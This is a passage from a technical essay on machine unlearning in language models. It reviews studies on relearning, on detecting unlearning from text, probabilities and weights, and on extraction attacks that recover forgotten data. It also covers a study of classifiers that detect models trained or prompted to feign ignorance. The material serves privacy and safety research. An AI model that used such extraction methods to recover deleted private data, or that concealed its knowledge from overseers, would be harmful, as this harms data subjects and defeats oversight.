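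The experiments support the weaker claim that training on outputs is not enough and that, with UNDO, more robustness takes more compute. They don't rule out a method that finds the relevant weights and damages only those. Siddiqui and colleagues report that their methods resist relearning much better than others after a single pass of unlearning, when the original training took 300 passes. That seems like fairly little compute, although the methods lose some accuracy and the forget set was only 1% of the data. The result fits Lee's view that the compute needed depends on how much has to change, but it counts against the idea that unlearning always takes nearly as much compute as retraining.

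Lee sees two ways around the problem. Companies already distil large models into smaller ones to make them cheaper to run, so unlearning before that step would add little to the cost. Developers could also confine a risky subject to a chosen set of weights during the original training, but they would have to decide in advance what they might want to remove.

Lee also accepts that suppression may be enough, depending on who might attack the model and how serious the risk is. The clearest case is a model that outsiders can only query. If two models give the same probabilities for every prompt, no prompt can extract anything from one that it couldn't extract from the other, even a jailbreak designed to get around a model's restrictions. For such a model, oracle matching would achieve everything that retraining does, and the first student would be as safe as its teacher, whatever remained in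 the student's weights.

The argument depends on the outputs matching on every possible prompt. Lee and colleagues measured the match on ordinary text like the students' training data. An attacker can write very different prompts, perhaps with a long Korean lesson before the question. The first student still has the structure for Korean in its weights, so it may well respond to such a prompt differently from the teacher, though the experiment did not test this.

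Users must also have no access beyond querying the model. That condition fails if the weights leak, the developer publishes them, or customers can fine-tune the model through the company's own service. The relearning test used less than 1% as much Korean as the original training, an amount a determined customer could easily obtain.

The developer can also bring the knowledge back by accident. Siddiqui and colleagues' models regained their knowledge of the forgotten photographs after further training on retained data alone, and a routine update might involve only that kind of training. Their test didn't include oracle matching, but it has the same weakness if recovery depends on distance from the original weights. A company that relies on matched outputs would therefore have to check them again after every update.

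## What an observer can still detect after a match

An outsider may want to find out whether a developer has removed something from a model, and what it was. An attacker could use this information to choose which models to attack, and in a privacy case it might reveal who asked for deletion. How much an outsider can learn depends on whether they can see only the model's outputs or also its weights and those of the original model.

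### Text answers only

If an unlearned model gives the same probabilities as a retained-only model for every prompt, no classifier can tell from the text which of the two wrote an answer. For a near match, the KL divergence between their distributions over whole answers sets a limit. When an answer is equally likely to come from either model, an observer can identify its source with an accuracy of at most

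$$\frac12+\frac12\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}}{2}}$$

With a divergence of 0.02 nats per answer, an observer who sees one answer can guess which of two equally likely models wrote it with at most 55% accuracy. Divergence adds up over independent answers, so after 100 of them it is 2 nats and the limit rises to 100%. A mismatch that is hard to notice in one answer may therefore be obvious in a hundred. Even a perfectly matched model can still answer anything that the retained-only model can answer from other data.

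*Unlearning Isn't Invisible* (Chen, Pal and colleagues, 2025) is the main study of what outsiders can detect. The researchers used RMU and NPO to remove WMDP's hazardous knowledge from four instruction-tuned models, then trained classifiers to tell each original model's answers from its unlearned version's. Half the training questions came from WMDP and half from MMLU. The researchers tested the classifiers on new questions from both sets and from UltraChat, a collection of ordinary chat requests. The table shows the classifiers' accuracy for RMU; guessing would score 50%. The last column is for classifiers that used the model's final-layer activations instead of its text.

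| Model | Text, WMDP | Text, MMLU | Text, UltraChat | Activations, lowest of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 91% | 54% | 50% | 98.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93% | 79% | 68% | 99.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 95% | 77% | 65% | 98.3% |
| Yi-34B | 94% | 96% | 87% | 99.9% |

With NPO, text alone gave at least 98.9% detection accuracy on every model and question set. NPO had visibly damaged some models. Yi-34B, for example, answered an ordinary MMLU question with a string of placeholder tokens, and its MMLU accuracy fell from 72% to 42%. Models unlearned with RMU often answered forget prompts incoherently but remained fluent elsewhere.

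Neither method trains a model to match the outputs of one that never saw the forget data, so the study shows which traces matching would have to remove but doesn't show that it would fail to remove them. The study also compares the unlearned model with the original rather than with a model trained only on the retained data. Such a model would presumably also answer many WMDP questions differently from the original, so high detection accuracy on those questions doesn't indicate poor unlearning. The results on ordinary prompts are more informative because unlearning should change little there.

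These accuracies are for single answers. If errors are independent and equally common for both models, a classifier with 65% accuracy would identify the right model over 99% of the time by majority vote over 101 answers. An outsider would have more trouble getting the training data, because each text classifier learned from the same two models it later had to tell apart.

*Seamless Deception* (Ashok, Armstrong and May, 2026) tested whether classifiers could detect models that had been made to conceal knowledge of a subject, such as athletes or wars. The classifiers' only input was short stories the models wrote on unrelated prompts, and the test models and topics were absent from the classifiers' training data. Accuracy was above 95% when the concealment came from gradient-based training. Ashok and colleagues attribute this to damage from that training, which made the text less fluent and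 more repetitive.

When the concealment came from an instruction in the prompt, classifiers were at most 73% accurate on models with about 8 billion parameters. They did no better than chance on Llama 3 70B, GPT-4 and GPT-5, even when trained on those models' own text. This matters for DUET because its teacher is the original model with an instruction to feign ignorance. The teacher's answers on unrelated subjects probably carry few traces of concealment, but the student's gradient-based training might add its own.

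### Output probabilities

Probabilities can reveal an answer that the model never writes. In *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) invented 400 people with postcodes, insurance numbers and other private details. They trained a language model to memorise the details, then tried to remove some of them with five unlearning methods, including gradient ascent and NPO. After gradient ascent with a KL penalty to protect other knowledge, the model usually gave nonsense when asked for a postcode. But when Hu and colleagues chose the least likely letter or digit at each step, they recovered up to 97% of the postcodes.

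The unlearning had pushed the true characters below all the alternatives. In a model trained only on the retained data, the true character has no special rank, so this procedure would produce a correct postcode of three letters and three digits about once in 18 million attempts. It would do no better on an unlearned model whose outputs matched that model's perfectly.

Some of the stand-in targets from earlier sections might still reveal the memorised token. Unilogit's target gives that token almost no probability. If the token is a digit in a postcode and the other nine digits share the rest evenly, each of them gets about 11%. An observer could then identify the true digit as the least likely one. SHRED's target of zero would have the same effect. This is an inference, since Hu and colleagues tested neither method, and it assumes that the student fits its target closely. The attack also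 requires probabilities for unlikely tokens, so a service that reveals only the few most likely ones would make it much harder.

*ForgetMark* (2026) creates such a deficit deliberately. A developer makes a model unlearn a few chosen answers and can later prove ownership by showing that it assigns those answers abnormally low probabilities.

The spread of the probabilities can also reveal the topic of the forget set. On WMDP questions, the entropy of Zephyr-7B's next-token distribution, a measure of the model's uncertainty, was 1.96 in the original model, 3.88 after RMU and 0.001 after NPO. RMU hardly changed the entropy on MMLU questions. Using entropy and similar statistics, Chen and colleagues could tell with over 70% accuracy whether a prompt concerned the forgotten subject, although one of those statistics also requires the original model's probabilities. A model that matched one trained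 only on the retained data would have the same entropy. A student of an untrained teacher would probably be detectable by its high entropy.

### The model's weights

Someone with the weights can inspect the hidden layers while the model runs. In Chen and colleagues' study, this method detected unlearning with nearly perfect accuracy, even for Zephyr-7B on ordinary questions, where classifiers working from text did little better than chance.

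To locate the trace that unlearning leaves, researchers collected activations from 3,000 answers to MMLU questions and found the directions in which these varied most. RMU had shifted the activations along such directions in the layers it edits, most clearly in Yi-34B. The final layer showed no such shift along any single direction, but a classifier could still tell the models apart by combining many directions.

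These classifiers did not always work on other models. One trained on Zephyr-7B was about 99% accurate on Qwen2.5 14B and Yi-34B but 75% accurate on Llama 3.1 8B. One trained on Llama was between 49% and 58% accurate on the other three, so an outsider can't rely on a detector trained on a different model.

A detectable difference does not prove that a model was unlearned. Networks trained from different random seeds arrange their hidden features differently, so a classifier might well distinguish two models trained on the same data. A proper test of a match would therefore need to compare the unlearned model with several models trained only on the retained data.

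Matching a reference model's outputs may leave traces of the forget data in the unlearned model's weights, whereas retraining without that data leaves none. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* showed this by finding that matched models relearned quickly.

*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) describes one way an answer can remain in the hidden layers without affecting the output. Suppose moving the last layer's hidden vector in some direction raises the logit of every token, including "2004" and "2005", by 3. The probabilities stay the same, so the model can store information along that direction without changing what it writes.

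Their formal theorem is less convincing than this argument. It assumes that part of the hidden vector varies randomly and independently of the prompt, but in their own set-up the network computes the whole vector from the prompt.

Reisizadeh and colleagues also trained a new output layer for each hidden layer, using part of the forget set, and tested each one on the rest. One question from MUSE-News asked when Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. A model unlearned with NPO answered 2004, but a new output layer on its layer 28 gave the correct year, 2005. They found substantial leakage on TOFU, MUSE and WMDP, though this one answer could have been a lucky guess. As with linear probes on image classifiers, the fair baseline is the same procedure applied to a model trained only on the retained data.

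### Both the original and the unlearned model

Exact retraining doesn't protect against an observer who has both the original model and the retrained one. The original still contains the forget data, and the two models differ most on the content that the developer removed. The definition of unlearning in the first section doesn't cover this case, because it compares the unlearned model only with a retrained one.

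Suppose a hospital's model completes a patient's record with "diabetes" at 50%, "gout" at 20% and "asthma" at 30%. After the hospital retrains the model without that record, the probabilities are 70%, 25% and 5%. Only asthma became less likely, so the record probably said asthma, though an observer who saw only the original model would have guessed diabetes.

In *Breaking the Gold Standard*, Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025) used this idea to build an extraction attack. It favours words to which the original model gives a higher probability than the retrained model does, which is roughly UCD's correction in reverse. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5 and Llama 2 7B on several datasets, then produced the retrained models by fine-tuning the same pretrained weights without 10% of the data. The attacker knew the question or the first half of each forgotten text. The table shows how often the attacker recovered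 the rest exactly, with Phi-1.5 first and Llama 2 7B second.

| Dataset | Retrained model only | Original model only | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE-News | 0.4% / 1.3% | 10.1% / 38.4% | 22.4% / 43.8% |
| TOFU | 0.5% / 1.0% | 7.0% / 9.3% | 12.0% / 13.3% |
| WMDP biology papers | 0.9% / 0.6% | 6.9% / 5.0% | 19.2% / 7.5% |

In a test on invented medical records, the attacker recovered 14% with the original model alone and 21% with both models. Retraining protected the data well against someone who had only the new model, but someone who had kept the original could extract more than they could before the deletion. The gain was usually larger for Phi-1.5, which had memorised less of the MUSE text. The original and retrained models shared their pretrained weights, and retraining a large model from scratch might add unrelated differences that make the comparison noisier.

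Wu and colleagues tried two defences. Adding ten times as much unrelated data as forget data during retraining reduced the recovery rate only slightly. Adding enough noise to the training steps reduced it to about the rate an attacker achieves with the original model alone, but nearly destroyed what the model had learned from the retained data. No change to the new model can lower the rate further, because the attacker can always ignore the new model and query the original.

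Comparing weights can reveal what a developer removed without any guess about its wording. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Your Unlearning Gives You Away*, did this for image and video generators:

1. Subtract the original weights from the edited ones.
2. Take a long list of words and compute the internal signal that each word sends to the changed layers.
3. Choose the word whose signal accounts for most of the change, then the word that accounts for most of the remainder, and so on.
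4. Stop when no remaining word stands out.

For most unlearning methods, this approach recovered the exact set of erased concepts every time, without knowledge of the method or the number of concepts. ESD trains the generator toward altered outputs for the unwanted concept, much like the stand-in targets in earlier sections. Deng and colleagues recovered the exact set for every ESD model with one or three erased concepts and for 94% of those with five. When they compared the models' images instead, they found on average only 16% of the five concepts, even when told how many to look for. The erased concepts were common objects, and the word list always included them. A private person's name would be harder to find unless the observer already had a list of candidates.

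*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) finds the main directions in which fine-tuning changed a language model's weights and flags any prompt that produces unusual activity along them. On three unlearned models, the method detected between 36% and 95% of the questions on forgotten topics, with few false alarms. One of the three was Who's Harry Potter, which was trained on text that replaced facts about the books. No published test of trace detection appears to cover a language model matched to a retained-only model, and the Who's Harry Potter test seems to be the closest. *Reviving Your MNEME* (2025) compares a model's activations before and after unlearning, using unrelated text, to find features that unlearning has suppressed.

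Comparing weights would probably work well against oracle matching, because it starts from the original model and every difference comes from the unlearning. It would probably work poorly against retraining from a new random seed, which changes nearly every weight, but the observer could still compare the two models' outputs, as Wu and colleagues did.

### Marks left by an imperfect reference

An observer without access to the original model can compare a model's behaviour on one subject with its behaviour on similar subjects. A model trained only on the retained data should treat the forgotten subject like any other subject missing from its training data, but a model trained to match a poor reference may not.

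| Possible mark | Reference that could leave it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal where a guess is expected | The original with an instruction, or an early chat checkpoint | Refusals measured in DUET, detection inferred |
| True answer less likely than all alternatives | Targets that set its probability near zero | Measured by Hu and colleagues for other methods, inferred for these targets |
| Sudden drop in ability on one topic | An untrained network or a small model | Measured by Chen and colleagues for RMU and NPO, inferred for these references |
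| Another family's phrasing | A model from another family | Measured between whole models, inferred for a single topic |

A refusal is a sign of unlearning only if the model answers similar questions about people it has never heard of. An observer could ask for the birthplaces of 20 invented people and of one real person whose data may have been unlearned. If the model makes up birthplaces for the invented people but refuses to answer about the real one, someone has probably intervened. If it refuses all 21 questions, the observer can't tell whether the real person was singled out. A developer who prefers refusals to guesses could therefore hide the unlearning by training the model to refuse questions about everyone it doesn't know.

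A drop in ability is harder to hide. RMU reduced Qwen2.5 14B's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 80.5% to 29.7%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while its MMLU score fell only from 77.6% to 76.2%. A model that had learned ordinary biology but never read the hazardous material could presumably rule out some wrong options and score higher. A student matched to a small clean reference might show a milder drop, such as writing well about most novelists but clumsily about one.

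Sun and colleagues, cited by Chen and colleagues, built classifiers that could identify which language model wrote a text from its word choice and formatting. Similar classifiers might catch a student that had picked up another model family's style on forget prompts. The developer could try to prevent this by rewriting the reference's answers in the student's usual style before training, but that might not remove every trace. When Chen and colleagues had another model paraphrase Llama 3.1 8B's answers to MMLU questions, their accuracy in detecting RMU fell only from 78.9% to 78.1%, so most of what they detected did not depend on the exact wording.
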